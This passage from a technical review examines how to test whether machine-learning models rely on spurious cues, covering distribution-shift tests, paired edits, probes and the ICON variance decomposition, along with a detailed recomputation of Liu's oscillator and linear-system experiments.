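Bersch and colleagues warn against adding the gap between original photographs and composites to this decline. Even the best-matched composites involve resizing and pasting, which may lower accuracy whatever the background. They therefore compare composites with other composites. *Noise or Signal* edits both of its test sets for the same reason.

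Reversing the link is a harsher test. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determined the label, while colour matched the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the test. At $p = 0.98$, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy approached 99% in training but was 14% in the test. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both. One that used only colour would have scored 2% in the test, so the ordinary classifier must have used shape to some extent.

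Reversal makes reliance easy to see because the cue now indicates the wrong answer rather than no answer. It is also close to the worst possible shift. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searched for the target data on which an ordinarily trained classifier would do worst, given that only the colour mechanism could change, and found data with the colour link flipped. A score on reversed data therefore predicts error in deployment poorly, unless the link might really reverse there.

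A third option keeps the link and changes the variable's own spread or timing. Liu tripled the rate at which the outside force fades and doubled the size of its jolts, but left the oscillator's own parameters alone. The force still acts on the oscillator in the same way, so this shift tests whether a model depends on how large and how lasting the force was in training. However, the larger jolts also reach the oscillator, which changes the target and can change the noise floor, so extra error need not come from reliance.

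The most direct method edits the variable in individual inputs and compares each input with its edited copy. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, score the effect of a visual cue $q$ on an image $x$ as

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same image without the cue and $z_c$ is the model's score for the class it chose on the original. On Waterbirds, they keep the bird fixed and remove or replace the background. This can reveal reliance in an image whose predicted label stays the same, which accuracy would miss. Wang and Lu then keep only the pairs in which the effect exceeds a threshold. That suits their purpose, which is to trace how a cue's influence moves through the layers, but an average over the pairs they kept would overstate how much the model relies on the cue in general.

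Editing pictures always risks changing something else, but *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses an edit that provably leaves the right answer unchanged. Its model predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will find the smaller value of a mathematical function, using 59 statistics computed from a sample of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving that order cannot affect their search. The researchers reran the algorithms on all 240 test functions and found their relative performance identical.

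The stretch changed 23 of the 59 statistics. The model's $R^2$ fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model given only the other 36 statistics scored 0.45 with and without the stretch. The first model also received those 36 statistics but had learned to rely on the 23 that changed. Tanaka and colleagues also tested algorithms that use the values themselves. For those algorithms, the stretch also changed the right answer, so a drop could also mean that the model had failed to follow that change.

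### A worked example with two cues

A small example shows how the measures and shifts interact. Suppose a model predicts a target $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Its inputs are a system measurement $x$, equal to $s$ plus noise of variance 1, and an environment cue $e$, equal to $s$ plus noise of variance 0.25. All quantities are Gaussian, and the two noises are independent of each other and of $s$.

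The best predictor weights each source by the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for $x$ and 4 for $e$. The prior knowledge that $s$ lies around 0 with variance 1 counts as one more unit, giving

$$\hat s = \frac{x + 4e}{6}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.167 .$$

A predictor that ignores the cue does best with $x/2$, whose error is 0.5. Training for accuracy therefore favours the predictor that uses $e$.

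Now break the link by making $e$ independent of $s$ and $x$, while keeping its variance at 1.25. The first predictor's miss is $s - \hat s = \tfrac{5}{6}s - \tfrac{1}{6}n_x - \tfrac{4}{6}e$, where $n_x$ is the noise in $x$. These three terms are now independent, so the error is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{4}{6}\right)^2 \times 1.25 \approx 1.28 .$$

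The degradation ratio is 7.7, and the predictor now does worse than always guessing 0, which would give an error of 1. The error of $x/2$ is still 0.5.

A milder shift leaves the link in place and raises the noise in $e$ to a variance $v$. The first predictor's error is then $(2 + 16v)/36$. At $v = 1$ this is 0.5, the same as the error of the predictor that doesn't use the cue. The table adds an intermediate case and a reversed link, where $e$ equals $-s$ plus its original noise.

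| Test data | Error of $(x+4e)/6$ | Degradation ratio | Error of $x/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.167 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance of $e$ raised to 0.5 | 0.278 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance of $e$ raised to 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| $e$ independent of $s$ | 1.28 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Link reversed | 2.39 | 14.3 | 0.5 |

The ratio compares a model's error under the shift with its own earlier error, and any value above 1 in this table correctly shows that the first predictor relies on $e$. The absolute error shows which model to use under the shifted conditions. At a noise variance of 0.5, the first predictor has lost accuracy but is still much the better choice. At a variance of 1, its ratio is 3 and the other predictor's is 1, although the two are equally accurate. A model that always guessed 0 would also have a perfect ratio of 1 under all of these shifts.

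To test whether reliance is harmful, a tester therefore needs a shift beyond the break-even point. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition for testing whether a model has learned causal features. The shift should reverse the non-causal correlation or weaken its signal enough relative to the noise.

A milder shift is enough if the aim is only to measure reliance. In the formula $(2+16v)/36$, each unit of added noise variance raises the error by $16/36$, the square of the predictor's weight on $e$. A tester could therefore recover the size of that weight, $2/3$, without looking inside the model. This works because the predictor is linear and the added noise does not affect the target. For a nonlinear model, the increase in error would depend on which values the cue takes.

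### A cue that the model carries but does not use

A third model has activations $(x, e)$ and output weights $\tfrac12$ and 0. A linear probe recovers $e$ perfectly, but the output is $x/2$, so the error stays at 0.5 whether the tester adds noise to $e$ or breaks or reverses its link to the target. Both results are correct, because the model encodes the cue without relying on it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a real network in a setting close to this case. They trained the image encoder DINOv2 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird stood over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They then added penalties on the output's response to the background's direction in the activations. If the activations vary along a direction, a linear output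 layer's reliance on that direction is zero exactly when the layer's weight along it is zero.

The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst group, and the penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With three of the penalties, the original background probe still separated land from water almost perfectly, although the model had nearly stopped using the background. Some of the other penalties reduced the probe's score to near chance, so models that perform similarly on the shifted data can have very different activations.

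### Splitting the error on shifted data

Tanaka and colleagues make the link between reliance and error exact. They divide the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target $y$ that the core part lacks. In use, it carries none. Let $h(z)$ be the model's prediction, and let $\bar h(z_{\text{core}})$ be its average over the values that the spurious part takes in use when the core part is held fixed. Then, with all averages taken over the data in use,

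$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}}) - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - \bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big].$$

The first term is the error of the predictor averaged over the spurious feature. The second is the variation in the output that the feature causes. This variation is positive whenever the output changes with the feature and zero otherwise, so removing it always lowers the error.

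The formula requires the spurious part to be independent of the target given the core part in the shifted data. Expanding the square also produces a cross term, the average product of the averaged predictor's error and the variation. Independence makes this average zero because the variation is then unrelated to the error.

The two-cue example satisfies the condition when $e$ is independent of everything else. The averaged predictor is $x/6$, because $e$ averages to 0. Its error is 0.722, and the variation caused by $e$ adds 0.556, for a total of 1.28. The error of 0.722 is well above the 0.5 that $x/2$ achieves, because the model learned to rely on $e$ and gave $x$ too little weight, which averaging over $e$ does not correct. The second term therefore leaves out part of the error that the shortcut causes.

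The condition fails in the milder shift, where $e$ is noisier but still informative. With a noise variance of 1, the averaged predictor is $x/2$, its error is 0.5, and the variation is 0.667. The formula would give an error of 1.17, more than twice the true error of 0.5, because the variation moves the prediction towards the target more often than away from it. The same applies to the oscillator, where the force still helps to predict the position after the shift, so an increase in error there cannot be attributed to variation caused by a spurious feature.

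Tanaka and colleagues note that their 23 statistics do not fully meet the condition, because they also contain information that stays valid after the stretch. The argument applies only to the information that loses its relation to the target.

### Counter-evidence and paired edits in text

A cue in text is often harder to randomise than an image background, but a tester can look for examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes this search in an automated procedure. In its main task, a model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show whether the model relies on the word.

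The procedure first collects the counter-evidence, which consists of examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. It compares how often the model predicts the associated label there, $r_1$, with the rate in a control group without the cue, $r_0$. A one-sided two-proportion test checks whether $r_1$ is higher than chance would explain. In its standard form, the statistic is

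$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups and $r$ is the rate in both combined. Suppose that a model wrongly predicts contradiction for 12% of 1,000 sentence pairs with "never" and for 5% of 10,000 pairs without it. Then $z$ is about 9, far above the usual threshold of 1.64. In large samples a trivial difference can also pass, so the rates themselves matter too.

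This comparison is more specific than worst-group accuracy because it counts only mistakes where the model predicts the label associated with the cue. It cannot rule out that sentences with "never" differ in some other way that leads the model to predict contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use it only for screening, then use paired edits to verify the cues that pass.

To verify that a classifier uses a cue, one language model rewrites an example to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The test measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue changes. The cue counts as used if removing it lowers that probability by more than a set margin on average and the drop is statistically significant in a paired test.

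The classifier BERT used nine of the ten cues that the data supported. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same task, used six and showed no reliable response to three contradiction cues that BERT used. One cue had an odds ratio of about 10 in the data but did not pass verification for either model. A strong spurious association in the training data is therefore a reason to test for reliance, but it cannot replace the test.

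The same method confirmed none of 13 cues on two collections of film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from criticism. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise or blame express what the model should detect. But an unchanged prediction does not show that the model ignores these words, because an edit that removes one of them and has to preserve the sentiment will probably put another in its place.

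In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of the sentence, and when several cues occur together, the procedure normally removes them all at once. The measured change therefore reflects the whole edit, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper bound on any single cue's contribution. When they removed one cue at a time in a task on toxic comments, the number of cues confirmed for BERT fell from ten to nine.

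## What did the two tests show when applied to the same dynamics models?

Liu reports results from both tests for 100 small networks trained to forecast the driven oscillator. Some learned to forecast both the position and the outside force, while others learned to forecast only the position. The difference between the two groups was modest on the probe and very large on the performance test, so Liu called the performance test the more robust signature. But the shift in that test also made the force harder to forecast, so even a perfect model could have shown about as much extra error as Liu measured.

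### The models and their training

Liu simulated the equations of motion in time steps of $\Delta t = 0.05$. At each step, the position changed by $\Delta t\,(\gamma e - \alpha_s s - \beta_s s^3 + \sigma_s \xi_s)$ and the force by $\Delta t\,(\sigma_e \xi_e - \alpha_e e)$.

The cubic term makes this a version of the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of nonlinear dynamics. The fixed parameters were $\alpha_s = 0.5$, $\beta_s = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.3$ and $\sigma_e = 0.2$. The force's decay rate, $\alpha_e$, was 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3, and the coupling, $\gamma$, was 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5. Liu multiplied the random jolts by $\Delta t$, whereas simulations of random equations usually multiply them by $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. This weakens both variables' jolts by the same factor, which cancels out of the error ratios below.

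Each model was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the past it keeps. It received both $s$ and $e$ as inputs, in windows of 20 steps cut from 40 trajectories of 80 steps each. Liu held out a fifth of the trajectories for validation. "Unconstrained" models learned to forecast both variables, while "grounded" models learned to forecast only $s$.

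The two groups therefore had the same inputs but different tasks. An unconstrained model has to carry information about the force because the force is one of the variables it must forecast. Finding the force in its activations doesn't mean training went wrong, unless the researcher wanted a model of the oscillator alone.

### The published results

For the probe, Liu classed a model as environment-dominant if its largest single-unit correlation was with $e$ rather than $s$. For the performance test, Liu tripled $\alpha_e$, doubled $\sigma_e$ and computed each model's degradation ratio on 200 new trajectories.

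| | Unconstrained | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Models reported | 51 | 49 |
| Environment-dominant | 28 (55%) | 12 (24%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 41–68% | 15–38% |
| Median degradation ratio | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.66–1.89 | 0.97–1.08 |

If the groups did not really differ, a gap in the probe verdicts as large as 55% against 24% would arise by chance about twice in a thousand repetitions. But the gap nearly disappears when the threshold for the ratio of the two correlations rises from 1.00 to 1.05. Liu prefers the degradation ratio because it needs no threshold and its two distributions barely overlap ($p < 10^{-15}$). The tiny $p$-value shows only that the groups differ, though, and the cause could be their tasks rather than anything the models learned about the environment.

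The number of models is also unclear. Four rates, five couplings, two tasks and three random seeds make 120 runs, but Liu reports 100. According to the supplement, three configurations were each missing one seed, which accounts for only three of the 20 missing runs. Nine are missing from the unconstrained group and eleven from the grounded group. In the worst case for Liu's conclusion, none of the nine would have been environment-dominant and all eleven would have been. The split would then be 47% against 38%. That pattern is unlikely, but the probe result depends on why those runs are missing.

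### What a perfect forecaster would score

The following calculation is not Liu's. Suppose a model contains both equations exactly and uses the present position and force to predict one step ahead. Its only error comes from the next jolts, so its squared error is $\sigma_s^2 \Delta t^2$ for the position and $\sigma_e^2 \Delta t^2$ for the force. These are the noise floors of the two variables.

Liu does not specify whether the error of an unconstrained model covers both outputs. If it is the average over both, doubling $\sigma_e$ from 0.2 to 0.4 gives the perfect model a degradation ratio of

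$$\frac{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.09 + 0.16}{0.09 + 0.04} \approx 1.92 .$$

A perfect forecaster of $s$ alone has a ratio of $0.09/0.09 = 1$. Liu's medians were 1.82 and 1.00. On this reading, reliance on spurious variables isn't needed to explain the gap between the two groups, because the grounded models never had to forecast the variable that became noisier.

The unconstrained median is understandably a little below 1.92, because a real network makes some errors beyond the noise floor. If the shift leaves these errors unchanged, they add the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction and pull the ratio towards 1. Errors equal to 13% of the original floor would bring the ratio to exactly 1.82.

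The narrow spread of the ratios also fits this explanation. Half of them fell between 1.66 and 1.89, even though the coupling varied fifty-fold. The perfect model's ratio is 1.92 at every coupling and rate in the grid, because neither appears in the formula. Harm caused by the way a model uses the force would probably change with the coupling.

The calculation assumes that the models forecast one step ahead. Over a longer horizon, the stronger jolts to the force would also make the position harder to predict, so even perfect grounded models would have ratios above 1. The grounded models' median ratio of 1.00 suggests that the horizon was short.

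### Why a one-step forecast barely tests reliance on the rate

Tripling $\alpha_e$ seems to be a weak test of whether a model has learned the slow rate at which the force faded in training, because the force changes little over one step. At the fastest training rate it loses 1.5% of its value per step, and after the shift it loses 4.5%. A model that kept using the old rate would therefore predict the next force with an error of 3% of the present value.

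This miss is small compared with the jolts. Once the force has settled into its usual spread under the new conditions, the 3% miss adds about 1% to the unavoidable error on $e$. The degradation ratio would be 1.94 for a model that relied completely on the old rate and 1.92 for one that knew the new rate. At slower training rates, the difference is even smaller.

So the performance test could not have distinguished these two models, given the ordinary variation between training runs. A test over ten time units would distinguish them much better, because 37% of the force remains after that time at a rate of 0.1 but only 5% at a rate of 0.3.

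Doubling the jolts while tripling the rate also makes the force only slightly stronger. Its long-run variance is proportional to $\sigma_e^2/\alpha_e$, so the variance grows by a factor of $4/3$ and the force's typical size by about 15%. The shifted force changes more abruptly than the original and does not last as long.

### When leaving out the force makes the ratio worse

The force drives the oscillator, so a model that uses it to forecast $s$ is not relying on a spurious link. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that the distribution of a target, given its causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on variables other than the target. Liu's shift changes how the force evolves but not how a given force acts on a given position. A grounded model that has learned the correct equation for $s$ should therefore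 do as well after the shift as before. This reasoning doesn't cover an unconstrained model, because the force is also one of its targets.

A model that captures the oscillator's own law but omits the force mispredicts the next position by an extra $\gamma e_t \Delta t$. At the fastest rate in Liu's grid and the strongest coupling, this omission raises the squared error by 93% in ordinary conditions. The force is somewhat larger after the shift, so the omission adds more error, and the model's degradation ratio is about 1.17, compared with 1 for a model that uses the force correctly.

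Here the model that does not use the environment variable has the higher ratio, so it looks less robust than the model that relies on the variable. Taking the higher ratio as a sign of reliance on the environment would therefore identify the wrong model.

The benefit of using the force also varies greatly across Liu's grid. At the weakest coupling and the same rate, leaving out the force raises the error by only 0.04%, so learning about it barely helps a grounded model, whereas at a coupling of 5 it helps a lot. The figure of 24% for environment-dominant grounded models pools these cases, and a separate figure for each coupling would be more informative.

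### Repairing the comparison

The simplest fix is to score both groups on the position $s$ alone. This would require no new training, because $s$ is already one of the unconstrained models' two outputs. If the unconstrained models' ratio on $s$ were close to 1, the noisier target would explain the published difference. If it stayed well above 1 while the grounded models' ratio did not, something about the unconstrained models would still need explaining.

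Another repair is to subtract the noise floor from each error before comparing them. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use this idea to compare a model's performance across distributions. They define regret as the model's error on a distribution minus the lowest error that any model of the same class achieves there:

$$\text{Regret}_P(f) = R_P(f) - \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g).$$

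Their small example shows why the subtraction matters. One distribution always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecaster must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the guess for both. The worst squared error is 0.29 for a guess of 0.3 and 0.26 for a guess of 0.6, so 0.6 looks better. But most of the error on the second distribution comes from its randomness, which no guess can avoid. The worst regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so 0.3 is better by that measure.

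Freni and colleagues make the same correction for squared error. If the model class includes the best predictor for each environment, regret equals the error minus that environment's noise variance. This is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction, which does not depend on how noisy the environment is.

Liu's supplement gives ratios for the oscillator models but not the errors used to calculate them, so nobody can apply this correction to the published figures. The table shows what a ratio of 1.82 would mean for models at different distances from the noise floor. It again assumes an average over both outputs and omits the common factors, so the floor is 0.13 before the shift and 0.25 after it.

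| Training-condition error, relative to the floor | Excess error before the shift | Excess error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6% above | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 13% above | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 50% above | 0.065 | 0.105 |
| 100% above | 0.130 | 0.223 |

The same ratio could come from a model whose avoidable error almost vanished, stayed the same or grew by 72%. The published ratio is therefore not evidence that Liu's models relied harmfully on spurious variables, although the noise calculation does not rule out such reliance.

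In a simulation, the experimenter knows the noise floor. With real data, the experimenter can estimate it by training a new model of the same kind on shifted data and measuring that model's error on held-out shifted examples. Agarwal and Zhang do something similar when they estimate regret from samples. The new model will usually be worse than the best possible model, so its error will usually overstate the floor, and subtracting it from the original model's error will make the original model look better than it is.

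Subtracting the floor is suited to diagnosing what a model has learned, but it is not always the right basis for choosing a model. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which ordinary worst-case error arguably selects a better model than regret does, because the model it selects has much lower error on the harder distribution and almost no more error on the easier one.

### The sweep of linear systems

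The oscillator experiment was meant to extend a larger result. Liu had trained 2,695 encoders on linear systems of the form

$$s_{t+1} = a_s s_t + c\, e_t + \text{noise}, \qquad e_{t+1} = a_e e_t + \text{noise},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_e$ set how long each variable persists and $c$ is the coupling. Each encoder was a small network with 64 hidden units that turned the pair $(s_t, e_t)$ into a single number $y_t$. A predictor multiplied this number by a constant $\alpha$ to forecast the next one, and training minimised

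$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1} - \alpha y_t)^2\big].$$

Liu then measured what share of each encoder's sensitivity went to $s$ rather than $e$. The shares ranged from 0.08 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.49. Just under two thirds of the encoders were below 0.5, but only 0.6% were below 0.3. Most encoders therefore responded to both variables to a similar degree, and few responded almost entirely to the environment.

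The training objective makes even this hard to interpret. It compares the encoder's output with a later output of the same encoder, so shrinking every output reduces the error. Multiplying the outputs by 0.1 cuts the error by 99% without the encoder learning anything about prediction. Liu prevented this shrinking in the linear encoders used for comparison by requiring their weights to have a total length of 1. The supplement doesn't describe such a limit for the networks.

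Liu reports that the networks' average error was 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's. Shrinking the outputs to about a twelfth of their size would be enough to produce this improvement. It would also shrink both derivatives by the same factor, leaving the sensitivity shares unchanged, so the mean share could have stayed close to its untrained value.

It is also unclear which systems the average covers, though this is a smaller problem. According to the supplement, Liu kept only those in which $|c|$ was less than 1 minus the larger of $a_s$ and $a_e$. But the systems with the highest and lowest shares include one with $a_e = 0.95$ and $c = -0.95$, which this rule excludes, and others with $c = 0.98$, a value absent from the stated grid. The rule was also unnecessary, since a system of this form is stable whenever $a_s$ and $a_e$ are both below 1 in absolute value.

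### Recomputing the two-variable counterexample

Liu's theoretical argument rests on one worked example, with $a_s = 0.05$, $a_e = 0.98$, $c = -0.90$, and noise variances of 0.05 for the system and 0.10 for the environment. The encoder is a weighted sum $y = w_s s + w_e e$ with $w_s^2 + w_e^2 = 1$. Liu finds that the loss is lowest at an angle of 43.7° and concludes that prediction shifts the encoder away from the system.

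An angle of 43.7° corresponds to weights of 0.72 on $s$ and 0.69 on $e$, so the optimum gives slightly more weight to the system. Its distinguishing feature is its tiny variance. The table shows the example recomputed from Liu's formulas. The last column shows how much of the encoder's variance one step ahead its present value can predict.

| Encoder | Weights on $s$ and $e$ | Variance | Liu's loss | Predictable share |
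|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 1, 0 | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92.5% |
| Environment only | 0, 1 | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96.0% |
| Liu's optimum | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |
| Most predictable combination | 0.48, −0.88 | 4.44 | 0.117 | 97.4% |

The coupling is negative and the environment changes slowly, so $s$ stays close to $-0.9e$. Adding the two variables in nearly equal amounts cancels most of their shared slow movement and leaves a small, almost random remainder. The encoder at Liu's optimum does not usefully track the environment, as its correlation is only about 0.12 with $e$ and 0.13 with $s$.

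The loss is low because there is very little variance to predict, even though the encoder predicts almost none of it. Liu observes that the optimum nearly coincides with the direction of smallest variance, and thinks this explains why a penalty on variance would not restore the system-only encoder. A simpler explanation is that minimizing the loss already favored low variance.

The example still shows the literal claim of Liu's theorem, that the system-only encoder need not minimise this loss. It also gives some support to the broader concern once variance no longer affects the score. The most predictable combination puts more weight on the environment than on the system (0.88 against 0.48 in absolute value). These weights are comparable because the two variables have similar variances. The environment alone is also somewhat more predictable than the system alone.

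The flaw in the loss is easier to see with the coupling switched off. The loss of each single-variable encoder then equals the variance of that variable's own noise, which is 0.05 for the system and 0.10 for the environment. The system's encoder has the lower loss, although only 0.25% of the system's variance is predictable, compared with 96% of the environment's. How slowly either variable changes does not affect either loss. This conflicts with Liu's summary that the best encoder represents the environment whenever the environment is slower or less noisy than the system.

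Liu also examined an encoder judged only on how well it forecasts the next $s$. Using $s$ alone gives an error of 0.174, while using $e$ alone gives about 0.050, which Liu describes as the sharpest form of the failure of grounding. But under the equation of motion, the next position is $0.05s - 0.90e$ plus noise, so an encoder that combines the variables in those proportions reaches the noise floor of 0.05. It puts nearly all its weight on the environment because the environment mostly determines the next position in this system.

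Liu reports that in larger systems, with up to 100 environment variables, the optimal encoder's sensitivity to the system falls to about one part in a hundred million, and its error is 92% lower than a system-only encoder's. The published gaps imply that the lowest loss was about 0.10 at each of the three sizes, the same as the noise variance of a single environment variable. The system-only encoder's loss rose from about 0.70 to 1.27, so the gap grew because that encoder got worse.

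### Evidence from objectives that prevent shrinking

Methods that learn by predicting their own outputs usually include a safeguard against shrinking those outputs. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the one in slow feature analysis, which looks for the features of a data stream that change least over time. Each feature must have unit variance. Otherwise, an encoder could make its features perfectly slow by setting them all to zero.

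JEPAs use a regulariser for the same purpose. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) shows that when the regulariser holds the distribution of the activations fixed, an encoder can lower the prediction loss only by making its next activations less uncertain given the present ones. Of the sets of variables that an encoder has the capacity to represent, the best encoder represents the one whose present values carry the most information about that same set's next values.

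Under this theory, an encoder may represent a variable that is hard to predict if it helps to predict others, as the colour of a traffic light helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. In controlled image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that a probe could read such a variable more easily as it became more useful for predicting the rest. Liu's force would be both predictable, because it changes slowly, and useful for forecasting the position. A properly normalised encoder may therefore represent it even if the encoder has learned the dynamics correctly.

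There is separate evidence that training an encoder to predict can make it encode slowly changing surroundings instead of the system variable. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, studied contrastive training, in which a model must match its prediction to the correct future frame among decoys. One of their two models scores each match only by the angle between vectors, so shrinking its outputs cannot improve its score.

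They used the moving dot from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* and real videos of a swinging pendulum. They added noise with adjustable persistence to each frame, ranging from a new pattern in every frame to one pattern for the whole video. Unlike Liu's force, this noise did not affect the motion. They then froze the encoders and trained simple probes to recover the dot's position or the pendulum's angle.

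With fresh noise in each frame, the probes did about as well as networks trained directly to predict those quantities. With fixed noise, their error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise became stronger. In the pendulum model, the activations had formed a ring that followed the angle, but fixed noise broke the ring into clusters, one for each video.

The failure came from the choice of decoys. Decoys usually come from other videos, so the model can reject them by recognising the fixed pattern, without learning anything about the motion. When Gulati and Nemenman took the decoys from other moments of the same video, where every frame shares the pattern, probe errors under fixed noise fell to about the level of the directly trained networks. The largest remaining errors occurred when the noise persisted for about as long as the video, and longer videos reduced them.

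## When do probes give the wrong answer?

A probe can give an environment variable a high score when the model does not rely on it, or a low score when the model does. False alarms come mostly from correlations in the audit set and from information the model encodes but does not use. Misses occur when the activations encode the variable in a form the probe cannot detect, or when nobody thought to test for it.

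### Correlations in the audit set

Suppose a layer encodes a variable $x$ exactly but contains no information about another variable, $c$, beyond what $x$ provides. If $c$ and $x$ have a correlation of $r$ in the audit set, a linear probe for $c$ can still predict it from $x$, with an expected $R^2$ of $r^2$. At a correlation of 0.6, the probe would score 0.36 even though the layer does not encode $c$ itself.

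Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ICON decomposition*, using simulated images whose causes were all known. Of 100 labelled variables, 15 affected the images. The other 85 had no effect on the images, and therefore none on a model's activations, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for irrelevant variables increased 8- to 12-fold.

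The same thing happened with real photographs of skin conditions. Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with no microscope lens in view, then pasted a lens artifact into some of the melanoma pictures in the audit set. As they increased the share of melanoma pictures with the artifact from 10% to 90%, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, and the probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total over 18 variables. All nine audits used the same model, so the rise in the score must have come from the audit data. An activation that responds to melanoma also predicts the lens well if most melanoma pictures contain one.

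Rane and colleagues assume that the lens's true importance in the last two layers is zero, because the model never saw a lens in training. That is plausible but not certain, since a classifier can react to an unfamiliar object. Comparing the model's outputs on individual pictures with and without the lens pasted in would show whether this one does.

The simplest control is an audit set in which the environment variable is independent of the target and of the other variables. If the data do not allow that, an auditor can fit and score the probe within one class at a time. Among melanoma pictures alone, for example, recognising melanoma does not help predict the lens.

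### Dividing a layer's variance among the variables

Rane and colleagues propose a statistical control, ICON, which considers all the labelled variables together. It estimates how much of a layer's variance belongs to each one:

1. Put the activations in a table $H$, and the variables and the target in a table $C$. Scale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of activations, $h_1 = Hu_1$, and the weighted sum of variables, $Cv_1$, that have the largest covariance, with $u_1$ and $v_1$ of length 1. This technique is called partial least squares.
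3. Subtract from each table what its own weighted sum predicts, and repeat to get $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Regress each $h_i$ on all the variables. The share of the layer's variance that the variables explain through $h_i$ is
$$\frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(h_i)\, R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)},$$
where $\gamma_i$ holds the slopes that predict each activation from $h_i$, and $R_i^2$ is the fit of the regression.
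5. Divide that share among the variables. Add them to the regression one at a time, starting with the largest squared weight in $v_i$, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
6. Add up each variable's credits. Whatever remains of the layer's variance is the unexplained share.

The fifth step reduces false alarms because it doesn't credit a variable with variance that a stronger one has already explained. Suppose a single activation equals the diagnosis $y$, and the lens $c$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $y$. A linear probe for the lens has an $R^2$ of 0.81, but ICON attributes all the variance to the diagnosis and none to the lens.

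The same rule can hide real reliance on the lens. Suppose instead that the activation is $0.6y + 0.4c$. The diagnosis has the larger covariance with it, 0.96 against 0.94, so it enters first and is credited with 97% of the variance. The lens is credited with only 3%, even though its weight is two thirds as large as the diagnosis's. If the two were uncorrelated in the audit set, the shares would be 69% and 31%. Using ICON therefore does not remove the need for a balanced audit set.

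In the simulation, Rane and colleagues varied each cause and measured how much of the layer's variance followed, which gave the true shares. They scored a method's error as half the sum of the absolute differences from those shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers nearest the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative. With an error of 0.34, ICON still assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong variables. The comparison favours ICON over probes, because the true values are shares of variance and probe scores are not. At the output, ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

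On the skin classifiers, ICON attributed less than 1% of the labelled importance to the lens in every audit of the clean model. For models trained with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma pictures, this share rose to 43% at the output. Early layers of the clean model encoded the lens, as they should, because it was visible in the pictures, but later layers filtered it out.

ICON and the probe also gave different rankings for a model that estimates age from brain scans. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, probably because retired people are older. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other variables combined. Rane and colleagues checked both rankings with independent tests. For six of the eight top-ranked variables, they could build test sets in which the variable no longer correlated with age, and the model's error did not change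 significantly. They could not do this for the other two, one of which was employment status. They also tested whether the output depended on each variable once age and the other variables were known. They found small dependences for exactly the three variables that ICON had ranked highest after age.

### Probes that use the wrong features

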